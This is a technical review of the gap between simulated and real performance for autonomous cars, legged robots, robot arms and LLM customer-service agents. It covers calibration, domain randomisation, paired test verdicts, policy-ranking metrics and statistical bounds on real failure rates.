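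The most direct remedy is to replace the faulty model. *R-CARLA* (2025) kept CARLA's sensor simulation but replaced its model of the vehicle's motion, which reduced the difference between simulated and real lap times for a go-kart from 5.48 to 1.03 seconds. Errors in different corners can still cancel out in the total lap time, so engineers should also compare individual turns. In *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing* (2026), a detailed model reproduced the car's general behaviour, but small errors in motion grew into position errors in two turns, and the real engine responded more slowly than the simulated one because of turbocharger lag.

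### Robot joints and ground contact

*QuadVerse* (2026) names actuators, ground contact and vision as the main sources of mismatch between simulated and real legged robots once engineers have calibrated the robot's mass. Real motors and gears don't deliver exactly the torque the software commands, and simple actuator models leave out delays and complicated friction. The robot's feet also strike the ground repeatedly. Simple models treat that ground as rigid and uniform, but real ground gives way and varies from place to place.

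Small errors in geometry change the timing of contact. If the real ground is a centimetre lower than in the simulator, a foot descending at 0.5 m/s lands 20 milliseconds late, and until then that leg supports no weight. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes the stability of two-legged walking as highly sensitive to the contact model.

To find out which part is wrong, engineers can measure the joints while the leg is off the ground. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) did this by sending a real leg and simulated ones the same command, which swung the joints back and forth at rates rising from 0.1 to 25 cycles per second. In a separate test, the robot stood with one foot on a force plate, which measured the force between foot and ground.

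Roboticists call the calibration of a simulator's physical parameters "system identification". In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) hang a robot in the air, swing all its joints for about 20 seconds and record their positions. They then replay the commands in 4,096 simulated copies with different parameters. A search program generates new parameters near those of the copies whose motion is closest to the recording, and repeats the process. It fits the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot, or 49 parameters for a robot with 12 joints.

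On ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing 53 kg, the fitted delay was 7.5 milliseconds. The team trained one walking controller in the fitted simulator and another in a simulator with no actuator model. With the controller trained without an actuator model, the real robot failed to walk forwards and a crane had to catch it. With the controller from the fitted simulator, it walked at about 0.85 m/s when commanded to walk at 1 m/s.

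Parameter values are hard to separate from discrepancy here too. Multiplying the motor controller's gains, the inertia and the damping by the same number leaves the joint's motion unchanged, so the team had to fix the gains at their known values. In one joint of another robot, the fitted motor inertia was about four times the value expected from the motor's parts. Bjelonic and colleagues attribute this partly to an underestimate of the leg's inertia, which the fitted value compensated for, just as the fitted g compensated for drag on the falling ball. The inflated value does no harm in a walking simulation, but it would mislead anyone who used it to design a new motor.

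System identification doesn't always need special equipment. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) fitted an actuator model to joint positions alone. The model's average position error on recordings not used for fitting was as low as 7.5 milliradians, compared with 14.2 for a model trained on test-stand data. The test-stand data consisted mostly of steady states, so they contained little information about how the actuator behaves when the motion changes.

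### Learned corrections and world models

When an error has no convenient formula, engineers can train a neural network to supply the correction. *ASAP* (2025) replays recorded motion of a humanoid robot in a simulator, where the simulated robot drifts away from the recording. A network learns to alter each command so that it stays close:

next state = f_sim(s, a + Δa)

Here s is the robot's current state, a is the recorded command and Δa is the learned correction. *Contact-UAN* (2026) corrects commands in a similar way but gives its network only the recent position errors and speeds of the joints, to reduce overfitting. The simulator still applies its laws of motion to the corrected command, so the correction is an error term inside the equations, like the embedded corrections in the previous section. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive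 Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a more flexible version that corrects the motor torque at every simulation step, which is more often than the controller issues commands.

Bjelonic and colleagues also tested ANYmal with an actuator network, an established correction of this kind. The controller trained with it also walked at about 0.85 m/s. But when the robot hung in the air, the joint positions simulated with the network were off by about five degrees, and the fitted physical parameters reproduced the motion better. An early version of the network had needed about four minutes of data with torque measurements, while the physical fit needed 20 seconds of joint positions. A network is more attractive when engineers don't know which physical effect is missing, but no data support its correction for motions outside its training data.

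A learned world model replaces more of the simulator with a network that predicts the next state or camera image from the current one and the system's action. *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025) trains such a model on a simulator's output, then fits a correction to transitions recorded in the real environment, so the real data are needed only to learn the difference. But a world model takes its own predictions as input, so its errors can grow from step to step like those of the surrogates described earlier. Its predictions may also violate conservation laws unless developers build those laws into the model.

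### Training over varied settings

Engineers can also leave the simulator's errors uncorrected and train the controller to tolerate them. In domain randomisation, they vary settings such as friction, mass, lighting or camera position during training, so that the controller has to learn behaviour that works across the range. *RoboSeek* (2025) tested this on a real robot in four tasks, including pouring milk and scooping cereal. The success rate averaged 74 per cent with randomisation and 33 per cent without it, compared with 89 per cent in simulation.

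Randomisation can achieve this without making the simulator any more accurate. Suppose engineers train the braking software with friction values between 0.5 and 0.9. It learns to start braking 41 metres before an obstacle, which is far enough for the slipperiest of these roads, so it also stops safely on the real road, where the friction is 0.7. But the simulator can't predict the real stopping distance. It gives anything from 23 to 41 metres, depending on the friction setting, and nothing in the training compares those settings with the real road. Engineers still have to find out the real friction if they want to test different software in the same simulator or predict how often it will crash.

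*Physical AI* points out that varying conditions in a simulator protects only against the variations engineers chose to include. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the car would need 68 metres to stop. Varying the friction also does not directly protect against an unmodelled delay or a misaligned camera.

*SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which every simulated setting is arbitrarily close to reality and the trained controller is still unsafe. This can happen because training for the highest reward pushes a controller towards the limit of what is safe in the simulator. If the training range for friction is 0.70 to 0.80 and braking later earns more reward, the controller learns to brake 29.1 metres before an obstacle. On a real road with a friction of 0.69, the car needs 29.5 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 2.4 m/s. A safety margin protects against this better than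 training on more settings within the same range.

Choosing how widely to vary conditions in training is partly trial and error. *AffordSim* (2026) varied object positions in training for a task in which a real robot places a banana on a plate. For one control model, success rose from 10 per cent with no variation to 50 per cent with a 20-centimetre range, then fell to 40 per cent at 30 centimetres. Each setting had ten trials, so the fall is a difference of one success. The wider ranges also came with more training demonstrations, which may account for some of the rise. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), varying the camera's position and the table's height helped more than varying the lighting, the background or the clutter on the table, and varying all of them helped most.

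Software trained on a wide range of settings can be too cautious, driving slowly because it brakes for ice on every road. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses a compromise in which engineers fit the distribution of settings to real recordings, so that training concentrates on plausible values. Bjelonic and colleagues did not randomise the robot's dynamics, though they still varied ground friction, terrain and pushes. Their ANYmal robot used 32 per cent less energy per unit of weight and distance than an earlier one, which they attribute to a straighter-legged gait that accurate simulation made possible. However, the earlier robot was an older version, so the controller may not account for the whole saving.

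### Cameras

Camera simulators usually draw the scene from 3D models of roads, vehicles and people. Their images can have the wrong textures, lighting or road markings, and often leave out dirt on the lens and sensor faults. The simplest way to measure these differences is to compare simulated and real images from the same viewpoint. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images. Its purely simulated images scored 0.21 for obstacles and 0.23 for lanes.

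Such scores don't establish how perception software will react to an image, and neither does whether the image looks real to people. Suppose a simple detector multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results and reports a car if the total exceeds 50. If the simulator makes every pixel with a positive weight one brightness level (out of 256) too bright and every other pixel one level too dark, the total rises by 100. Few people would notice the difference, but the detector might report a car on an empty road. Random errors of the same size would typically change the total by only about 1, but a simulator's errors are systematic, so they are more likely to add up.

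A more relevant measurement is to run the same perception software on the real and simulated images and compare its outputs. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) does this with software that outlines objects, and calculates how much the outlines overlap. Even when the outputs match, the software may be relying on different features in each image. For example, steering software might follow the lane markings in a real image but a row of trees in the simulated one. The two outputs would match until the road and the trees went in different directions.

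Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* by running three fixed perception programs on 96 real street images and on counterparts produced by ten image generators. One generator's images had an average structural similarity of 0.25 to their intended appearance, yet the drivable area that the software found in them had an overlap score of 0.58 with the area found in the real images. Another generator's images had a higher similarity, 0.59, but a lower overlap score, 0.38.

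To see which parts of an image the software relied on, Safaei and colleagues searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift its output by a set amount, and mapped where the change fell. They compared the maps for the real and generated images. In a further set of 60 pairs, agreement between the outputs was almost uncorrelated with the difference between the maps (−0.07 to −0.02). Image similarity also did not predict the difference between the maps for steering or lane lines, but more similar images tended to have more similar maps for the drivable area (a correlation of −0.41 between image similarity and map difference).

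These maps are noisy, and calculating them differently changed the ranking of the generators for two of the three programs. Training generators to produce matching maps also gave no significant improvement. Safaei and colleagues therefore offer the comparison as a diagnostic. A mismatch is a good reason to examine an image pair, but the car might still drive the same way on both images.

Neural reconstruction narrows the visual gap by building the scene from recordings of a real place. One common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered views match the recorded images. *Cam2Sim* (2026) applied it to a recorded drive and produced images closer to the originals than CARLA's standard rendering did. The method is less reliable when the car leaves the recorded path, because the new view may include surfaces the camera never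 saw, such as the far side of a parked lorry.

*DISCOVERSE* (2025) measured how much realistic rendering helps robots. Averaged over its real-robot tasks, controllers trained in its simulator succeeded in 55 per cent of attempts, against 14.5 per cent for those trained in MuJoCo, a standard robot simulator. Randomly changing the training images raised these figures to 86.5 and 26.5 per cent, but didn't make up for MuJoCo's less realistic rendering. Controllers trained on real recordings did best, at 98.5 per cent.

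### Lidar and radar

Lidar measures distances with reflected laser light, and radar uses radio waves. A simple lidar model calculates the exact distance to the surface each ray hits. In reality, rain and fog weaken the light, and dark or mirror-like surfaces may return nothing. Radar waves can bounce off several surfaces before they return, so a real radar may report an object where there is none.

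Engineers measure the deviation by scanning the same scene in the real world and in the simulator. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation*, which used a small test vehicle, simulated lidar distances to obstacles were wrong by 0.11 metres on average and 1.07 metres at worst. The simulated car in the braking example had 1.5 metres to spare, so the average error is too small to matter there, but the largest would use up most of that margin.

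To narrow the gap, engineers add weather, surface reflectivity and missing points to the sensor model and fit these effects to real measurements. Radar has received less of this work than lidar. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), covers 5 studies of radar models and 14 of lidar models.

The companies that make the sensors know the most about their flaws but have commercial reasons to keep them secret. *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions* (Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad, 2025) reports the experiences of carmakers, suppliers, test-track operators and researchers who worked on one project. Participants complained that suppliers did not provide accurate sensor models and that the available ones were "black boxes" to everyone else. A carmaker can compare such a model's output with a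 real sensor's, but without knowing which effects the model includes, the carmaker has little basis for trusting it in untested weather.

### Other road users

The easiest way to add traffic is to replay the recorded movements of real vehicles. These movements are realistic, but the vehicles don't react to the tested car, a limitation that *DriveE2E* (2025) acknowledges in its benchmark. Suppose a recorded car followed 15 metres behind the original driver at 20 m/s, and the tested software slows to 15 m/s. The replayed car closes the gap in three seconds and hits the tested car, although a real driver would probably have braked. Replay can also miss a crash that would happen in reality, which is more dangerous. A replayed driver who gave way to the original car gives way again, even if the tested car pulls out so late that a real driver could not have stopped.

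Traffic that follows programmed rules does react, but perhaps not as people do, so engineers fit traffic models to driving logs. The simplest models give each simulated driver a few parameters, such as a preferred gap and a reaction time, which engineers adjust until the simulated speeds and gaps have the same distributions as the recorded ones. In a learned model, a network predicts each driver's next movement from the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. In simulation, the predicted movements determine the network's next inputs, so a learned driver can drift into situations that no log contains.

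Matching the distributions is only a partial test, as it was for the weather model whose seasons were half a year out of phase. A traffic model might reproduce every recorded gap between cars, but its simulated cars might brake half a second late when another car cuts in, and at 20 m/s they would travel ten metres further in that time. Ordinary driving logs also contain few emergencies, so the model has the least data on the situations that a safety test most needs to reproduce. Engineers should check it separately on recorded cut-ins and hard braking that they did not use to fit it.

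### Timing and computing hardware

Many simulators stop the simulated world while the driving software computes, so even a slow program appears to react instantly. On the road, a car at 20 m/s travels two metres for every tenth of a second the software takes. Timing also affects how often the software can correct its course. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) ran the same trained driving model in simulation at 10 and 20 updates per second. At the higher rate, route completion rose from 82 to 94 per cent, and departures from the route fell from 11.3 to 4.3 per kilometre. The overall driving score hardly changed, because penalties for other infractions increased when the car drove further.

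Sagmeister and colleagues found that the effect of leaving steering and brake delays out of a simulation did not fade at low accelerations, whereas the effect of ignoring weight shift between tyres did. Even without sensor noise, their results varied between identical runs, partly because the programs in the simulation exchanged data at slightly different moments. An analyst who runs each test only once could mistake this variation for a difference between two models.

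To measure delays, engineers need a common clock for the simulated and real data. Participants in Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad's study had trouble aligning the two datasets, and some had to do it after the tests. At 20 m/s, a 50-millisecond misalignment looks like a one-metre position error.

One remedy is to impose realistic computing limits. In the contest KE:SAI describes, the driving software must fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory and aim to produce a new plan every tenth of a second. Engineers can also add measured computing delays to the simulation, although Lambertenghi and colleagues found only two studies that do so.

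Connecting real hardware removes the need to model it. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the car's actual computer receives simulated sensor data. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives while the simulator adds virtual traffic. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation* combined a real vehicle with virtual objects and found that the camera and lidar data were closer to reality on every measure than in pure simulation. General Motors puts volunteers in real cars surrounded by a simulated world and records their eye movements and stress, according to AP's *How General Motors is simulating its way to autonomous driving* (2026). The volunteers replace a model of the human driver, but they know that the danger isn't real.

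Replacing a simulated part with the real one removes only that part's discrepancy, and the connection to the simulator can add a delay. This delay can cancel another error. Suppose a simulator still uses a friction of 0.8 instead of 0.7, but its connection to the car's computer delays braking by 0.18 seconds more than in the real car. From 20 m/s, the simulated car stops in 29.1 metres, the same as the real car. From 30 m/s, it stops in 62.7 metres, but the real car needs 65.5. If engineers then fix the delay without correcting the friction, the predictions at both speeds get worse. They can avoid this by measuring friction and delay separately instead of tuning the simulator to match the stopping distance.

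## Whether simulated test results hold on the real machine

An error in one component doesn't always change the result of a test. In the braking example, the simulated car stopped 1.5 metres short of the obstacle. The overstated friction hid a collision, but the average lidar error would not have changed the result. Engineers have to run the same test case in simulation and on the real machine to find out how often the results differ.

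Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement. In false confidence, the system passes in simulation but fails in reality, so a dangerous fault can go unnoticed. A false alarm is the reverse, and engineers may then look for a fault that exists only in the simulator, or reject a good system. A stricter pass mark in simulation reduces false confidence but causes more false alarms. If the simulated car had to stop at least three metres short of the obstacle, it would fail the braking test, as the real car does, but so would some cars that stop safely in reality.

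### Track tests with a full-size car

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, an open-source driving program. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. They simulated 1,294 cases with different timings for the pedestrian, and about 2 per cent were unsafe. They then chose seven cases to repeat on a test track, of which two had been unsafe in simulation, two clearly safe, and three safe but close to unsafe cases. They ran each case two to five times with a pedestrian dummy, for a total of 23 runs.

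| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 (confirmed failures) | 3 (false alarms) |
| Safe in simulation | 1 (false confidence) | 14 (confirmed passes) |

The simulated and track verdicts agreed in 19 of the 23 runs (83 per cent), but this figure depends on the mix of tests. Of the 1,294 simulated cases, about 26 were unsafe and 1,268 safe. If the track rates applied to all of them, about 16 of the unsafe cases and 85 of the safe ones would be unsafe in reality. The estimate of 85 is probably too high, because ten of the 15 track runs of simulated-safe cases came from cases close to unsafe ones, including the one unsafe run. Still, when nearly all simulated tests pass, even a low rate of false confidence can mean that most of the real failures are among the passes.

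In the only collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. More often, it alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass. Fremont and colleagues list several possible reasons the track results differed from the simulated ones, including errors in the car's starting position, sparser lidar data in the simulator and different computing hardware. They had so few runs because eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

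### Small cars and their digital twins

Small cars make it practical to run hundreds of paired tests. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre track, with a simulated copy of both. Three types of neural network steered the car from camera images, and all of them could drive 50 laps in either setting without leaving the track. The team then tested each network with 19 kinds of image distortion, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths each, for a total of 285 tests in each setting.

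The outcome was equally severe in both settings in 165 tests (58 per cent), worse on the real car in 76 and worse in simulation in 44. The simulated car completed its lap on the track in 86 tests, but the real car left the track in 25 of these (29 per cent). The published totals imply that fewer than a tenth of the simulated failures were false alarms. Some of the disagreement may come from the networks rather than the simulator, because the team trained one set on real images and another on simulated ones.

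The errors were in the opposite direction when the team added patterns designed to mislead the networks. Of these 36 tests, 16 ended worse in simulation and none ended worse on the real car. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images weakens the patterns. The simulator therefore made results look too good in one kind of test and too bad in another, so no single correction would work for both.

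The networks' uncertainty in simulation helped to identify which simulated passes were more likely to fail on the real car. The team estimated this uncertainty by switching off random parts of a network and measuring how much its output changed. Of the 42 simulated passes with high uncertainty, 21 failed on the real car, compared with 4 of the other 44. An engineer with time for only half of the real tests could use this measure to choose which to run.

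*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* looked for the causes of false verdicts by running the same two driving programs in four settings: full simulation, a real car with simulated sensor data, "mixed reality" (virtual objects added to real sensor data), and a fully real test. One program steered with a network trained on real camera images. The other detected obstacles with lidar and planned a path around them. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

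| Software and course | Fully real | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
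| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

The car failed in 7 of 29 real runs and 5 of 29 fully simulated ones, but none of the simulated failures corresponded to a run in which the real car failed. Comparing only the overall failure rates would have made the simulator seem fairly accurate.

The camera program probably raised false alarms on the hard course because the simulated images looked unlike the real ones it was trained on. In the unfamiliar room, the new background probably caused its errors in reality, while the simulator's simpler scenery did not. The team tested the cause of the lidar program's failures by giving its planner the exact positions of the obstacles. Neither the real nor the simulated car then failed in eight runs, so the real failures came from errors in detecting obstacles, which didn't occur with the simulator's cleaner lidar data.

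Mixed reality matched the real failure count in every row, which makes it the most promising of the three substitutes. But four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 16 to 84 per cent, so the match on the hard course is weak evidence that the rates are equal.

### When repeated runs or two simulators disagree

Simulated and real verdicts can differ by chance. Suppose a system fails a certain test 30 per cent of the time, both in reality and in a perfect simulator. If engineers run the test once in each, the verdicts will differ 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

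Chance may explain much of the disagreement between simulation and track in Fremont and colleagues' experiment. All four mismatches came from cases in which the track runs themselves gave different results. One case was unsafe in simulation, but on the track it was unsafe in two runs and safe in two. The team had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, so the runs were not identical. In another case, the closest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. To separate chance from simulator error, engineers need to repeat each case in both settings and compare the failure rates.

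Simulated runs also vary. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), 1 to 5 per cent of simulated driving tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator to be potentially flaky.

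*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running at the same time as possible causes of different results from the same test. The driving software can also contribute. When Fremont and colleagues simulated the same test five times, the car's path varied even though their simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from the driving software, Apollo, or its connection to the simulator. Forcing every run to be identical would make the result repeatable, but whether a borderline test passed or failed would still be arbitrary.

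The same test can also pass in one simulator and fail in another. Stocco and colleagues cite a study by Borg and colleagues that found low agreement between test results from two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a search for useful tests that favours cases with the same outcome in two simulators, on the grounds that these are less likely to be flaky.

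Comparing results from different simulators removes those that depend on the quirks of one simulator, but Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that agreement between simulators doesn't establish agreement with reality. Suppose each of two simulators misses 20 per cent of real failures. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 4 per cent. If both use the same idealised lidar model and miss the same failures, together they still miss 20 per cent, and their agreement makes the false passes look more convincing.

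### How rarely researchers compare verdicts

Paired verdicts are the most direct evidence, but few researchers report them. The October 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies. Researchers try to narrow the reality gap in 76 per cent of them and report some kind of validation or measurement in 94 per cent. But only 61 studies use metrics from more than one of four families (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and only three use all four. Safety outcomes such as collisions appear in 34 studies, and a rate of passes, failures or human takeovers appears in eight.

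Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that realism in one component of a simulator does not show that its test verdicts match those from the real car. More realistic camera images may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the verdict of a test that pushes the brakes close to their limit. Even studies that measure both sensor data and behaviour don't necessarily test whether errors in one cause errors in the other, and the survey could not determine how many do.

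They call for public collections of paired tests that report all four cells of the pass/fail table and separate routine cases from those near the pass mark. Without that separation, a developer could achieve high agreement by adding easy tests that any simulator would get right. Researchers can't build such a collection from past work alone, because 80 per cent of the studies report no public code, data or other test material.

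### Ranking robot controllers

Researchers who build robot arms often ask an easier question, which is whether a simulator can identify the best of several trained controllers, or policies. They usually compare success rates in simulation and reality with two measures. One is the correlation, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The other is the mean maximum rank violation:

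MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × v_ij

N is the number of policies, R is a policy's real success rate, and v_ij is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed in 30, 50 and 60 per cent of real trials, and the simulator swaps the best two. Those two each have a violation of 0.1, the difference between their real success rates, and the third has none, so the MMRV is 0.2/3, or about 0.067. An MMRV of zero means that the simulator puts every pair in the right order.

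*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five systems on the same 45 arrangements of household objects, both in simulation and on a low-cost robot arm. Four were learned policies. The fifth was an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, writes code to plan and place objects, while one of the four policies, Galaxea 0.5, does the grasping. None of the five had trained on real data from Hickok's robot.

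| System | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real robot | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 | 9 points |

The simulator ranked all five correctly, so the MMRV is zero. But of the 126 trials that succeeded in simulation, 57 (45 per cent) failed on the real robot, while only 10 of the 99 that failed in simulation succeeded on the real robot. One reason was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place. Hickok had also made many of the larger objects smaller in the simulator than in reality.

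A simulator can rank policies correctly even if every success rate it produces is wrong, because the ranking depends only on the order of the rates. Suppose a robot must place a part within 5 millimetres of its target, but the simulator counts anything within 10 millimetres as a success. Three policies have normally distributed placement errors with standard deviations of 4, 8 and 16 millimetres. They succeed in 79, 47 and 25 per cent of real attempts, and in 99, 79 and 47 per cent of simulated ones. The looser tolerance raises every rate by about 20 to 30 points but doesn't change the ranking, because more accurate policies still score higher.

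A simulator error can change the ranking of policies if it affects some more than others. A bin that is too heavy in simulation, for example, favours clumsy policies over careful ones. In Hickok's test, GR00T's lead over MolmoAct2 shrank from 31 points in simulation to 9 on the real robot. If the two had been closer in simulation, their order might have reversed. The simulated ranking matched the real one partly by luck, since the bottom two systems were only one success apart on the real robot. Hickok gives the MMRV a 95 per cent interval of 0 to 0.169.

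This simulator was good enough for choosing the best system, but not for checking whether a system succeeds at least 60 per cent of the time, because two systems reach that rate in simulation and only one does in reality. A few real trials, each paired with a simulated one, can help correct a biased simulated rate statistically, but they have to match the intended use.

Simulated success rates can be lower than real ones, so Hickok's recommendation to read them as upper limits doesn't hold for every simulator. In *DREAM* (2026), the simulator ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, but its success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. In *GSWorld* (2025), two policies averaged 50 and 55 per cent success in real trials but 41 and 43.5 per cent in simulation. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports a larger error. On a task that involved putting away a marker pen, three policies had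 real success rates of 60, 48 and 32 per cent but simulated rates of 20, 4 and 0 per cent. The simulator ranked the policies correctly, but a developer would have concluded from its results that the third could not do the task.

A good result for one simulator or set of policies may not carry over to another. In *SimFoundry*'s comparison, most policies did poorly in a second simulator, PolaRiS, especially on tasks where they had extra training on real data. Hickok cites a re-test of SIMPLER, an established robot simulator, in which the simulator's ranking of five policies agreed only weakly with the results of 1,115 new real trials.

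The two measures can also rank simulators differently. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), one simulator had a correlation of 0.24 with reality on a rope-handling task and an MMRV of 0.27. A version of the study's own simulator without colour adjustment had a better correlation, 0.71, but a worse MMRV, 0.34. The MMRV is more useful for picking a single policy, because it measures how much real performance could be lost if the simulator ranks policies in the wrong order.

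Most of these studies use few real trials. Researchers typically compare policies using only 20 to 30 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). If two policies both succeed half the time and each gets 25 trials, the difference between their measured success rates has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so the ranking from real trials may itself be wrong. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its simulator against reality on a single task with three policies. Two succeeded in both settings, and the third failed in both. Its developers explain that accurately recreating the simulated scenes in the real world is very difficult.

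Learned world models can also rank policies. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested four types of policy on four tasks, with 20 starting arrangements per task, and found that the world model's scores were biased but correlated strongly with real performance. However, the arrangements came from the same distribution as the world model's training data, so the test doesn't show how well the model would rank policies in unfamiliar situations. Hickok cites evidence that published world models often predict success for attempts that failed in reality.

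A simulator that ranks existing policies well may still be a poor guide for improving them. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) notes that small differences between simulation and reality can prevent gains in a simulated score from carrying over to the real robot. Tuning a policy can exploit the simulator's errors, just as optimising a design on a surrogate can exploit the surrogate's errors. A policy tuned in Hickok's simulator, for example, might rely on the heavy bin. Developers who tune a policy in simulation should therefore repeat the real-world comparison with the tuned version.

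### Simulated users

Developers often test customer-service agents based on language models on simulated customers, which are also language models. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the 165 airline and retail tasks of a test called τ-bench. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers, which were more polite and gave more information at once. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulation both underestimated and overestimated the agent's success on 18 retail tasks. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 31 per cent of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated attempts, though part of this difference may be chance because five attempts are few. It succeeded only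 39 per cent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated attempts. On the full set of retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate from 67 to 76 per cent. Simulated results differed from real ones by an average of 20 percentage points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 12 for speakers of Standard American English.

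## Estimating real failure rates from many simulated and few real tests

Paired tests show how often simulated and real verdicts differ. Anyone deciding whether to release a car or robot also needs to know how often it will fail in reality. Real tests measure this directly, but for a reliable system they take far too long.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a system passes all n of its real tests. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the rate at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

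(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A robot that succeeds in all 20 trials may therefore still fail about 14 per cent of the time (15 per cent by the approximation). After 300 successes with no failures, the bound is 1 per cent.

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

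That figure is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years of driving at the human death rate. More common events need less driving to test. Drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to demonstrate that rate.

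The calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, says it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that developers already had from their precautions. The message still describes the calculation as useful for exposing overoptimistic claims. Simulation can provide some of that earlier confidence if engineers can account for its errors.

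### Why more simulation doesn't remove the bias

Every case that fails in reality either fails in simulation too or passes there. The real failure rate therefore has an upper limit:

p_real ≤ p_sim + b

Here p_sim is the simulated failure rate and b is the rate of false confidence (simulated passes that fail in reality). If a million simulated tests all pass, p_sim is at most about 3 in a million. But engineers cannot estimate b from simulations alone. If they run 300 paired tests and find no case of false confidence, the 3/n rule bounds b at 1 per cent. The bound on the real failure rate is then also about 1 per cent, and running more simulations would not lower it.

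Strictly, both bounds have to hold at once, so their chances of being wrong add up. This makes little difference here. If an engineer allows a 4.9 per cent chance of error for b and 0.1 per cent for p_sim, or 5 per cent in all, the two bounds still sum to about 1 per cent.

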